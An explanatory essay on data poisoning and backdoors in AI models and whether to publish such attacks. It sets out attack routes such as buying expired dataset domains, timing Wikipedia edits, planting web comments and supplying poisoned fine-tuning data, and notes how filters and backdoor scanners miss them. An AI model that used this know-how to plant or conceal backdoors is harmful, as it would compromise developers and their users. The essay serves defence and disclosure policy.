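# Should data-poisoning and backdoor attacks on frontier AI models be published openly?

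## Poisoning, backdoors and the choices open to the person who finds an attack

In a data-poisoning attack, someone puts material into an AI model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Sometimes the misbehaviour stays hidden until the model's input contains a particular signal, in which case the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor and the signal its trigger. Researchers study these attacks mostly by carrying them out on their own models, and anyone who succeeds has information that would help both defenders and attackers. People in computer security have argued since the 1990s about what to do with such information. Their usual answer is to tell the maker of the flawed product first and the public later, which makes sense if the maker can fix the product in between. It is much less clear whether the maker of an AI model can do so.

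Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute to build a harmless example. They trained language models to write normal prose unless the prompt contained a chosen keyword, which made the models produce gibberish. Planting 250 documents in the training data was enough. The keyword is the trigger and the gibberish is the hidden behaviour. An attacker would want a more useful behaviour, such as leaking private data, but the attack would have the same structure.

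### From web pages to a finished model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well, and the steps from raw text to product are called the training pipeline. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, the pipeline starts with collecting a huge amount of data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure made for the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text alone (a token is a word or a piece of one). Some of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from OpenAI's own crawler. The rest includes private datasets from other firms, conversations with users of ChatGPT and Codex (subject to their privacy settings), text that AI models wrote, and examples that vendors made to order. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content*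 (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources and adds data from employees' use of internal models. Both companies filter what they collect.

In pretraining, the developer runs this text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning follows, on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material consisting of worked examples of good answers, human judgements of which answer is better, and tasks whose results a program can check. The developer then connects the model to an interface, filters and tools, releases it, and keeps updating it, largely through more fine-tuning and without repeating pretraining. Whatever pretraining put into the weights therefore remains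 after each update, unless later training happens to remove it.

An outsider can tamper with the first stage. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) observes that computer security normally walls systems off, whereas dataset creators "often invite the outside world in". Anyone can put a page on the web and wait for a crawler. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can only add text to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of the total, and who knows nothing about the model's design, fine-tuning or eventual use. The attacker's backdoor still survived clean fine-tuning and made the finished model run the attacker's commands while working as an agent on a user's computer.

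The researchers placed the documents in the training data themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have got past a frontier developer's filters. Also, 0.1% of ten trillion tokens is ten billion, which is a lot for one outsider to get onto the web, though a faint version of the backdoor appeared with only 2,500 documents. Outsiders also have a smaller way to add text to the training data, because some chatbot conversations are used for training.

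Suppliers have deeper access to the training process, because they sell private datasets, write made-to-order examples and provide some of the models that generate artificial text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the full paper on the gibberish experiment, points out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and that an attacker could become one. When a company builds on somebody else's model, the provider of that model is also a supplier, and the model may already contain a backdoor.

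An insider at the developer could in principle alter anything, including the data, filters, training code and weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a glossary and classification of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, uses the term "model poisoning" only for interference with the model or the training process, not with the data.

These attacks are hard to detect from outside. A backdoor that activates only on a trigger does not noticeably change ordinary test scores. In the largest models that Hu and colleagues trained, the poisoned versions averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The public also cannot look up whether a suspicious page was used to train a given model. According to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a review of the disclosures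 that EU law requires, no provider names the specific websites it crawls.

### What a patch does, and why a model has no direct equivalent

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is working code or material that uses it. A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability and that the maker can send to everyone affected. A mitigation, such as a filter that blocks suspicious inputs, makes an attack harder or less harmful but doesn't remove the flaw.

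In ordinary software, the flaw is often a few lines of code. The maker rewrites them, tests the result and releases the fix, which customers install on their own schedule. Microsoft and several other makers release fixes on a regular "Patch Tuesday". How long the whole process takes varies a lot. CERT/CC is a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988, and its *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes online services that can fix a flaw for most customers quickly, desktop software that each customer has to update, and household devices that may need physical replacement.

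For a trained model, this process fails at a different step. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can swap in a new version for everybody at once, but it has no fix to deliver. The behaviour came from an interaction between the data and the training algorithm, so there is no faulty line of code to rewrite. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) warned in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of security and AI specialists, that "patching" a model may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its normal work, and may not be feasible at all. Retraining also requires knowing which documents to leave out.

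Further fine-tuning is much cheaper, but it does not reliably remove backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government programme on detecting backdoors, describes backdoors that can resist all the standard kinds of safety training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training a model towards good behaviour deactivated backdoors from an earlier round of fine-tuning without eliminating them, so a developer who tested for the backdoor afterwards could easily conclude that it was gone.

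The only complete remedy is to withdraw the model. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) counts retirement as a proper fix alongside patching, and Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users corrupted it through conversation. But few developers will take a flagship product offline over a laboratory result. If a developer has released the weights for anyone to download, withdrawal is impossible because nobody can recall the copies.

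The contrast with software is one of degree. Most software flaws have a known fix, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems do not. But *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares attack testing in the two fields, notes that software also has some long-lived flaws with no patch, and that the industry copes by blocking particular exploits and making attacks harder.

The researcher's options also depend on what they have found. If a released model contains a backdoor, they can report it to the model's owner. But most poisoning research concerns weaknesses in how models are built, such as the finding that models trained on the open web can acquire backdoors. Replacing one model would not solve this problem, because the next model learns from the same web. CERT/CC faced a similar difficulty when it published a notice about a weakness common to all classifiers trained by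 gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. The inventors of gradient descent could not have fixed products already in use, and CERT/CC had no way of finding everyone who had built a product on the method.

### The range of choices

CERT/CC describes coordinated disclosure as a loop in which the finder of a flaw keeps asking what to do with the knowledge and whom else to tell, until there is nothing more to do and nobody else to tell. Someone who has found a way to poison a model has roughly the following options.

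1. Tell nobody. The finder keeps the result, perhaps for good.
2. Tell only the developers. They can start on defences, while their customers and other researchers know nothing.
3. Publish after a delay. The finder tells those who can fix the flaw, they all keep it secret for an agreed period (the embargo), and publication follows once a patch exists or a deadline passes. This is coordinated disclosure; an older name for it is "responsible disclosure".
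4. Publish the finding without the materials. The public learns that the attack works and what it achieves, but gets no recipe or working parts.
5. Publish everything to everyone at once, whether or not a patch exists. This is full disclosure.

Withholding means keeping the method, or the whole finding, from the public with no release date. It covers the first two choices and often part of the fourth. According to HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, earlier research on software found that neither immediate full disclosure nor permanent secrecy served society best.

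The options on this list combine two separate decisions, when to publish and what to include. A researcher could announce only the finding today and release the code in a year. In software, the two decisions usually go together. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* says that coordinated disclosures typically leave out critical details, such as the proof of concept (a working demonstration of the attack), to slow attackers down.

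Telling only the developers can also mean telling many organisations. A flaw in one company's model need only be reported to that company, but a flaw in training on web data would have to be reported to everyone who trains on web data. The 39 summaries that AIAL assessed, and the 20 more that were missing, give a rough idea of how many developers that is, though one developer can owe several summaries. A secret shared by so many organisations may not last long, and excluding the smaller ones would leave their users exposed.

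*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether the disclosure practices used for software should carry over to AI. It also raised the possibility that people should presume AI systems vulnerable until someone proves them secure, which would make private warnings about each new flaw unnecessary. That reasoning is strongest for a general finding that developers already expect. It is much weaker for a specific and surprising method, because a general presumption of vulnerability wouldn't tell developers how to stop it.

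### What a publication can contain

A paper on poisoning can report only that a kind of attack works on models of a certain size, given a certain level of access. Developers and their customers gain most from that, because they learn what they have to defend against, but attackers also learn that the attack is worth trying. Anthropic argued that its own result would help attackers only a little, since their main obstacle was getting material into a training set, and knowing the exact number of documents needed would not remove it. This seems right for a finding about how many documents an attack needs, but it would not justify publishing a finding about how to get them into a training set, which would remove that obstacle.

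The method, described in enough detail to repeat the attack, is most useful to other researchers, who can check the result and test defences against the attack itself. It is also quite useful to an attacker who could follow the instructions but could not have devised them.

The data are the poisoned documents themselves. People who build filters gain most from their publication, because they need examples to test a filter on, but for an attacker these documents are close to a finished exploit. Documents posted as a warning could also end up in the next model's training data, a risk that software exploits mostly lack. Anthropic names GitHub and Hugging Face, where researchers routinely post code and datasets, among its sources of training data. Putting the documents behind a login page would be a simple precaution, at least against OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers, which the companies say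 stay out of password-protected pages.

Code that trains and tests a poisoned model saves other laboratories months of engineering, and it is of limited use to an attacker who plants material on the open web, because the developer does the training. But code that generates the poisoned material lets people carry out the attack without understanding it. Hu and colleagues put code online with the paper describing their method.

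The last item is the weights of the backdoored model. Researchers working on detection gain most from these, since they can test their tools on a model whose backdoor they already know. An attacker gains little from a small laboratory model that no one uses. The danger is that someone removes the label and passes the model on as an ordinary one. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors in a supplied model persisted through the recipient's fine-tuning. The researchers who released the weights would also be unable to recall the copies.

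## What published poisoning attacks have shown, and which can be fixed

Published poisoning attacks exploit weaknesses either in how people collect training data or in how models learn from it. An example of a collection weakness is a dataset that points to a web address that has since changed hands. The people responsible for collection can usually change their procedures, and in at least one case they introduced something close to a patch. There is no comparable fix so far for weaknesses in learning, although some defences make those attacks harder.

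### Weaknesses in how people collect data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker had already got material into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could do that. They examined ten public image datasets, most of which pair each image with a caption. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers published lists of web addresses instead of the images, and each user downloaded the images from those addresses. The domain names in some of the addresses had since expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different images.

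For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year, and some addresses had already lapsed. The attack needed far less than 0.01%. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, the model they trained on it misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time.

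The researchers did not poison any data that others would use. They bought a few of the lapsed addresses, returned an error message to every visitor, and recorded more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already tried this attack, and found none.

The same paper describes a weakness in how datasets use Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, which were made on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time a bad edit to enter the permanent copy before a volunteer reverted it. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without editing anything, that an attacker could have got such edits into 6.5% of English articles. Across the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They thought account bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker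 well below these rates.

Before publishing, the team told researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged the problem. They also contacted the maintainers of all ten image datasets and proposed a fix based on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file does. The maintainer publishes the hash of each original image, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted hashes. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool responsible for roughly three quarters of the download traffic they saw.

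This fix is about as close to a software patch as the poisoning literature gets, because the fault was specific and a handful of people could correct it for everyone who downloaded the data afterwards. (Four of the six datasets are LAION's, so fewer organisations acted than the count suggests.) But it also rejects many harmless images. For one dataset, the researchers still had the original 3.3 million images. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 62% or so of the surviving images, because websites routinely resize, crop and re-encode pictures, and the check can't distinguish those changes from an attack. A looser fingerprint that tolerates resizing would keep most of them, but an attacker can design an image that passes it.

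The fix may not be widely used. Two older datasets of faces already included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all the downloading tools ignored them. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes. The check in img2dataset is optional, and there appears to be no public count of how many people turn it on. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a while and applying volunteers' corrections before release. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught in time from 50% to 90%. They report that they notified Wikipedia, but not that Wikipedia changed its procedure.

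They had no comparable fix for the Common Crawl archive, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and legitimate pages can change in any way. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, have since estimated how easily an outsider's text can get into training data through the archive. Their attacker can only post public comments on other people's websites. In a sample of 181,857 archived pages, 3.4% carried comments. Conversion to plain text preserved about 72% of the comments that the researchers inserted into their own copies of such pages, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed a standard set of filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, or roughly one success in 750 attempts.

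By that estimate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the finished dataset would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible for automated commenting. The true number may be higher, because they posted nothing on live websites and their estimate leaves out hidden spam protection. They also tested only one openly documented set of filters, and the large companies may use stricter ones. They found that online advertisements don't reach the training data, because the archive never records their contents.

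### How many documents a backdoor needs

Until 2025, researchers usually described how much data an attacker could poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This made large models look relatively safe, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

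The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (also called weights). Each model read about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest read more than 20 times as much as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, which produced 72 models.

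The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or more, although 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's. The researchers judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means visibly degraded writing. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training at each size, after the model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

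The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, shows up reliably only after fine-tuning. None of the 72 models went through safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would have survived it. The largest had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

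Souly and colleagues also tested a harmful behaviour, in separate experiments where the attacker could add examples to the fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. So the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data for a harmful behaviour too, but this attacker had much better access to the training data than someone who posts pages on the web.

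The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour and the setting. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor that makes an agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where those examples made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000. Adding clean data did not prevent the backdoor and helped to hide it, because models trained on many clean examples mostly behaved normally when the trigger was absent.

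*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) is an exception to this pattern. It used fine-tuning data to give models a favourable attitude towards a chosen person, country or religion. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, as 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A plausible reason is that this version of the attack had no trigger. Clean examples never contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to remove the model's response to it. A general attitude can show in any answer, so every clean example helps to weaken it. If this is right, diluting poisoned data with clean data is a reasonable defence against slanted opinions but a poor one against backdoors.

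### Harmful actions, later training and larger models

The experiments on the 72 models left two large questions open: whether poisoned pretraining data can plant harmful behaviour, and whether that behaviour survives later training. Hu and colleagues addressed both with their backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and tested each one after every stage of clean fine-tuning.

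Success depended heavily on the trigger. In one version, the trigger was ordinary text that could turn up in a user's own request, so the attacker had nothing more to do after planting the documents. Poisoning 0.1% of the data made the largest model run the command on 92.7% of test prompts. The other version used a rare string that the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, and it worked on 10.5% of prompts. For both figures, a prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure is generous, but the researchers note that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

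Clean fine-tuning did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model ran the command on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of fine-tuning and on 92.7% after the last.

These results still don't show a harmful attack that needs only 250 documents. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker supplies 100 million of 100 billion tokens. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare-string version worked on 1.4% of prompts, and with twenty times as much poison, it worked on 0.8%. They trained only one model at each of these levels, so the difference is probably noise. A backdoor that works this rarely could still be useful to an attacker with many targets, but it doesn't give the attacker reliable control.

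Larger models were easier to poison. Hu and colleagues trained all three model sizes on the same amount of text, so the comparison isolates the effect of size. With the ordinary-text trigger, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Fine-tuning experiments had similar results. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which examines small add-ons that people train to customise a model, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Draganov and colleagues tried to instil favourable attitudes towards 30 public figures, and succeeded with more of them as the models grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

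Graf and colleagues found the opposite after fine-tuning. They poisoned small models, of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to favour one company over a competitor. Before fine-tuning, the largest poisoned model favoured that company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. After clean fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the poisoning's effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

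The difference between a trigger and a general attitude may explain this as well. Ordinary conversation can weaken a preference between two companies because no hidden condition protects it. So Graf and colleagues' results don't show that fine-tuning protects large models against poisoning in general, nor do Hu and colleagues' results show that it never helps. For backdoors, which are the more dangerous case, the evidence suggests that larger models are more vulnerable. But the largest model Hu and colleagues trained had 4 billion parameters, and they say that confirming the trend at frontier scale would take far more computing power than they had.

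### What each remedy achieves, and what it costs

**Filtering.** A developer can try to remove poisoned examples before training. Filters work well against crude attacks. Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on a conventional backdoor dataset, in which a strange word marked the poisoned examples, and caught every one. On their own attack, the main filters caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which they wrongly removed clean ones. The researchers had told one of these filters, a language model, exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted. They tried eleven defences on the data in all, including having another model reword every answer, and none reliably stopped the attack. The most successful was a classifier trained on real poisoned examples, which a defender would not have, and it blocked the attack for one target out of four.

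*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports similarly poor results for two standard filters that look for unusual examples. When set to remove at most 5% of clean data, the filter for odd phrasing caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one test and none in another, because the poisoned examples looked more normal than the clean ones. A defender who knew this in advance could remove the most normal-looking examples instead, but the poisoned examples in the next attack might look different.

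Checking training examples one by one, even perfectly, could miss an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor when they made up an entire small fine-tuning set, but created a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. A developer who tested a suspicious batch separately and saw nothing wrong would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

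However, one defense has produced a strong result. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for datasets that combine different kinds of data, such as images and captions. Across 19 poisoned datasets, the filter caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and never less than 90%, while removing 5.4% of the clean ones. Three other filters caught between 7% and 47% on average. Part of the advantage probably comes from being able to check images against their captions, since plain text allows no similar check.

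If somebody built a filter this good for web text, it would cut 250 poisoned documents to about four, and the gibberish attack failed even with 100. The attacker could respond by planting some 15,600 documents, of which about 250 would get through, but that would take around sixty times as much work. The filter would also discard 5.4% of the clean text, or about 540 billion tokens from a dataset of ten trillion. Some developers might accept that loss, since they already throw away a great deal of badly written web text.

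A related measure is to have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison, but about two thirds of the false or slanted claims they tested survived. That is unsurprising, since a good rewrite preserves a text's claims.

**Provenance records** document where each piece of data came from and whether it has changed since. Hashes for image datasets are the only example here with measured results. They block every swapped image, but also many legitimate ones, and they can't help if an image was already bad when the maintainer first saw it. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately from the main page, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing successive copies of the same page. They did not measure how well any of these works. By their count, dropping every page with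 comments would remove only about 3.4% of pages and would close the route they studied, but it would not stop an attacker who sets up a website.

When a source turns out to be bad, the developer can also use records of where documents came from to find which ones to remove before training again.

**Further clean training** is the remedy that adds the least work, because developers fine-tune their models anyway. As described above, slanted preferences faded with this training, but the agent backdoor survived. A third result was in between. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor worked almost every time at first, then slowly weakened. How fast it weakened varied with how the poison had been spread through the training data, but they had only three cases and drew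 no rule from them. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to check whether the extra training worked.

**Backdoor detection.** The developer examines the finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It works partly because backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of their poisoned training data. Microsoft tested it on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it works with few false alarms. It requires access to the weights, so a company can scan its own model but its customers can't. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so it is much better suited to backdoors that produce gibberish or fixed commands than to those that produce, say, subtly insecure code. Microsoft advises using it alongside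 other defences.

The largest independent test had less encouraging results. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They told the defender which behaviour to worry about and provided the weights, but not the trigger or the training data. Three automated search methods never found a trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

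Trying candidate triggers one by one worked wherever the backdoor itself worked well, but Hughes and colleagues had included the real trigger among about 24,000 random candidates. A real defender would need luck or insight to include it. For a trigger made of two such pieces, the list grows to about 576 million, and each further piece multiplies it by another 24,000. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an abstract on a similar benchmark, similarly reports that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

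Partial detection can still be useful. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to the trigger of a well-known test backdoor. None of them set it off, but an auditor with that result would at least know where to look. Once defenders know the trigger, they may be able to make a targeted repair. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes harmless backdoors that made models of 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. Switching off certain internal features suppressed the behaviour. This is the closest thing here to fixing the faulty lines in a program, but it requires knowing the trigger, which defenders usually don't.

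Slanted opinions are similarly hard to detect. When Draganov and colleagues questioned their poisoned models directly, a judging model flagged them as suspicious every time, but it also flagged the clean model 30% of the time. Direct questioning was much less effective on a version where the attitude appeared only after a trigger.

Retraining without the poison is the one remedy that should remove a backdoor completely. The clean models that Hu and colleagues trained for comparison never produced the attacker's command, whatever the prompt. If the poison was in the fine-tuning data, the developer can go back to the model from before fine-tuning and repeat only the later stages, but if it was in the pretraining data, the developer has to repeat pretraining, which is the most expensive stage. Either way, the filters that missed the poisoned documents the first time may well miss them again.

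Hu and colleagues regard restricting what the agent can do as the more practical defence, because none of these remedies is dependable. A company can run an agent in an isolated environment, give it few permissions, and require a person to approve risky commands. The backdoor stays in the model but is less likely to cause damage. They did not measure how well this works. These restrictions make the assistant slower and less capable for users. They also offer no protection against harmful words, such as biased advice, since there is no command to block.

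### Which attacks have a patch

The attacks differ a good deal in how far anyone can repair them.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | State of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped images in public datasets (Carlini and colleagues) | $60 a year and the public list of addresses | Patch, if the dataset has hashes and the user checks them |
| Timed edits to Wikipedia (Carlini and colleagues) | Ability to edit articles | Mitigations proposed; the paper reports no adoption |
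| Text planted in web comments (Graf and colleagues) | Ability to post comments | Mitigations only |
| Backdoors learned in pretraining (Souly and colleagues; Hu and colleagues) | Ability to get text into the pretraining data | Mitigations only |
| Hidden attitudes without a trigger (Draganov and colleagues) | Control over much of the fine-tuning data | Mitigations only, mainly dilution and direct questioning |
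| Hidden attitudes behind a trigger (Draganov and colleagues) | Control over much of the fine-tuning data | Neither a patch nor a tested mitigation that works reliably |

Even the patch for swapped images protects only later downloads. A model trained on swapped images before the fix would keep whatever it had learned from them.

The last row is the worst case for the defender, but it also requires the attacker to have the most access. In the trigger version, half of the 50,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. A supplier of fine-tuning data could arrange that, but an outsider with a website could not. The developer's best protection is to choose its data suppliers carefully, which prevents the attack but does not repair a poisoned model. A developer that has already fine-tuned on such a dataset can discard the resulting model and return to the earlier one, but only if it has reason to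 suspect the data.

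## The case for publishing everything

Supporters of full disclosure say the public should have the details of poisoning attacks even though most of them have no patch coming. They developed their arguments in disputes over security flaws in web servers and Windows, and researchers who publish poisoning attacks now make several of the same arguments.

### How full disclosure began

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw told the maker quietly. Once CERT/CC opened in 1988, they could report it there, and the centre would check the flaw, alert the makers and publish the details when a fix was ready. Bruce Schneier (2001), the founder of a security company, wrote in his newsletter that makers had no urgent reason to produce a fix because CERT/CC would not publish without one, and that many flaws went unfixed for years. Some makers threatened researchers who wanted to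 go public, or ran smear campaigns against those who did.

The Bugtraq mailing list started in 1993 as an open forum for vulnerability details that had previously circulated on closed lists of experts. Jeremy Rauch helped found SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. In his 1999 essay *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, he wrote that full disclosure aimed to give people enough information to judge their own risk and act on it. Members often posted exploits, but he did not consider exploits the purpose, and the list encouraged members to tell the product's maker before posting.

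The quarrel with software makers peaked in 2001. That summer Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), spread through Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye had published a detailed notice about the flaw, and critics blamed the notice for the worm. In October, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, accused researchers in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) of handing criminals the blueprints for their weapons. He wanted researchers to work with the maker until a patch was ready, and then to publish only which products were affected, how bad the damage could be and what users should do. According to The Register's *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* (2001), which was itself hostile to the essay, large companies and security vendors liked it and nearly everyone else panned it.

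Bugtraq also lost the trust of some contributors. Symantec, which sells security software, bought SecurityFocus in July 2002, and Virus Bulletin's *Bugs galore* (2002) reported that worried contributors had already set up a replacement list. The Full-Disclosure list opened the same month, for people who disliked having a moderator decide what appeared on Bugtraq. Its members often posted exploit code for unpatched flaws. Many software makers at the time had no email address for reports of flaws, and some later posted their own notices to the list.

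In 2003 the Organization for Internet Safety, a group of software makers and researchers that included Microsoft, recommended waiting 30 days before publishing vulnerability details. A member of the Full-Disclosure mailing list declared that the days of full disclosure were over. Georgi Guninski (2003) replied that it was "alive and well", and that without published details defenders would struggle to reconstruct attacks from their network records. The Bugtraq mailing list later went quiet, but a security researcher relaunched it at the DEF CON conference in August 2026, according to a Bugtraq press release (2026).

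### What its supporters argued

Their most common argument was that attackers often know about a flaw already. Rauch wrote that exploits could circulate for months or years before anyone told the software's maker, and that others sometimes surfaced while the maker was still working on a patch. If so, secrecy mostly keeps defenders from learning about the flaw. Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq for many years, used Code Red as an example in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (2001). He pointed out that Code Red built on an earlier worm, whose author had exploited a different flaw in the same Microsoft software without any public details. He added that Code Red did not attack the server in the way eEye had described, so eEye's details had probably not helped its author.

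Culp gave the opposite account, listing Code Red among five worms whose authors, he said, had all used published techniques, in some cases down to the same file names. Levy's account of Code Red is more specific, but it covers only one of the five worms, and he accepted that the announcement of the flaw had triggered Code Red's release. It is also hard to check what attackers knew in secret. In 2003 a member of the Full-Disclosure list claimed to have seen intrusions through a Windows flaw at least a month before anyone published it, but another member, Matthew Murphy, didn't believe the claim.

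A second argument was that users have a right to know about flaws. Darren Bennett (2003), a systems administrator replying to Murphy, compared a researcher to a locksmith who shows that a brand of lock is easy to open. "How can consumers make good choices without ALL of the information?" he asked. Schneier gave the example of Niels Ferguson, a researcher who found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but withheld the details because he feared prosecution. Intel dismissed the flaw as theoretical, and without the details, potential buyers had to take either Ferguson's word or Intel's.

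Culp replied that an administrator needs to know how to fix a flaw, not what causes it, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to bring on a headache. This is a good reply when there is a patch to install. Without one, people who understand the flaw can sometimes protect themselves in other ways. Levy noted that few makers of security scanners had updated their products to detect the flaw behind the earlier worm, because its details had never been made public.

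Both men have a point about poisoning. A company that runs an AI agent can restrict what the agent may do as soon as it hears that backdoors are a realistic danger, without knowing how to create one. But people who build filters for training data, like Levy's scanner makers, need to know what the attack looks like.

Supporters also thought that software makers acted only under pressure. Schneier argued that the pressure had to include details and working code. If a researcher described a flaw vaguely, the maker could deny it, and if the researcher explained it without code, the maker could call it theoretical. Code also let outsiders check that a patch worked. Culp answered that patches for the flaws behind the worms had been available for as much as a year, but few users had installed them. Pressure on the makers had therefore produced patches in those cases but had not protected the users.

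Finally, supporters said that secrecy favours insiders. After Code Red, some people proposed a closed group of companies and experts who would share the details among themselves. Levy wrote that "any group of the size being proposed is bound to have leaks" and listed three exploits that had leaked from smaller groups. He also noted that, for $2,500 a year, any attacker with a business name, a P.O. box and a website could in theory join a CERT/CC programme that gave advance notice of flaws. This objection is stronger for poisoning, because everyone who trains on web data would have a claim to membership.

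Rauch also argued that open discussion teaches people to stop making the same kind of mistake, and this argument suits poisoning better than any of the others. His example was the buffer overrun, in which a program writes more data into a space than the space can hold. He was too optimistic in thinking that years of discussion had left very few new exploits of this kind, since the worm before Code Red used such a flaw. But AI developers, too, can avoid a weakness in their next model only if they know about it.

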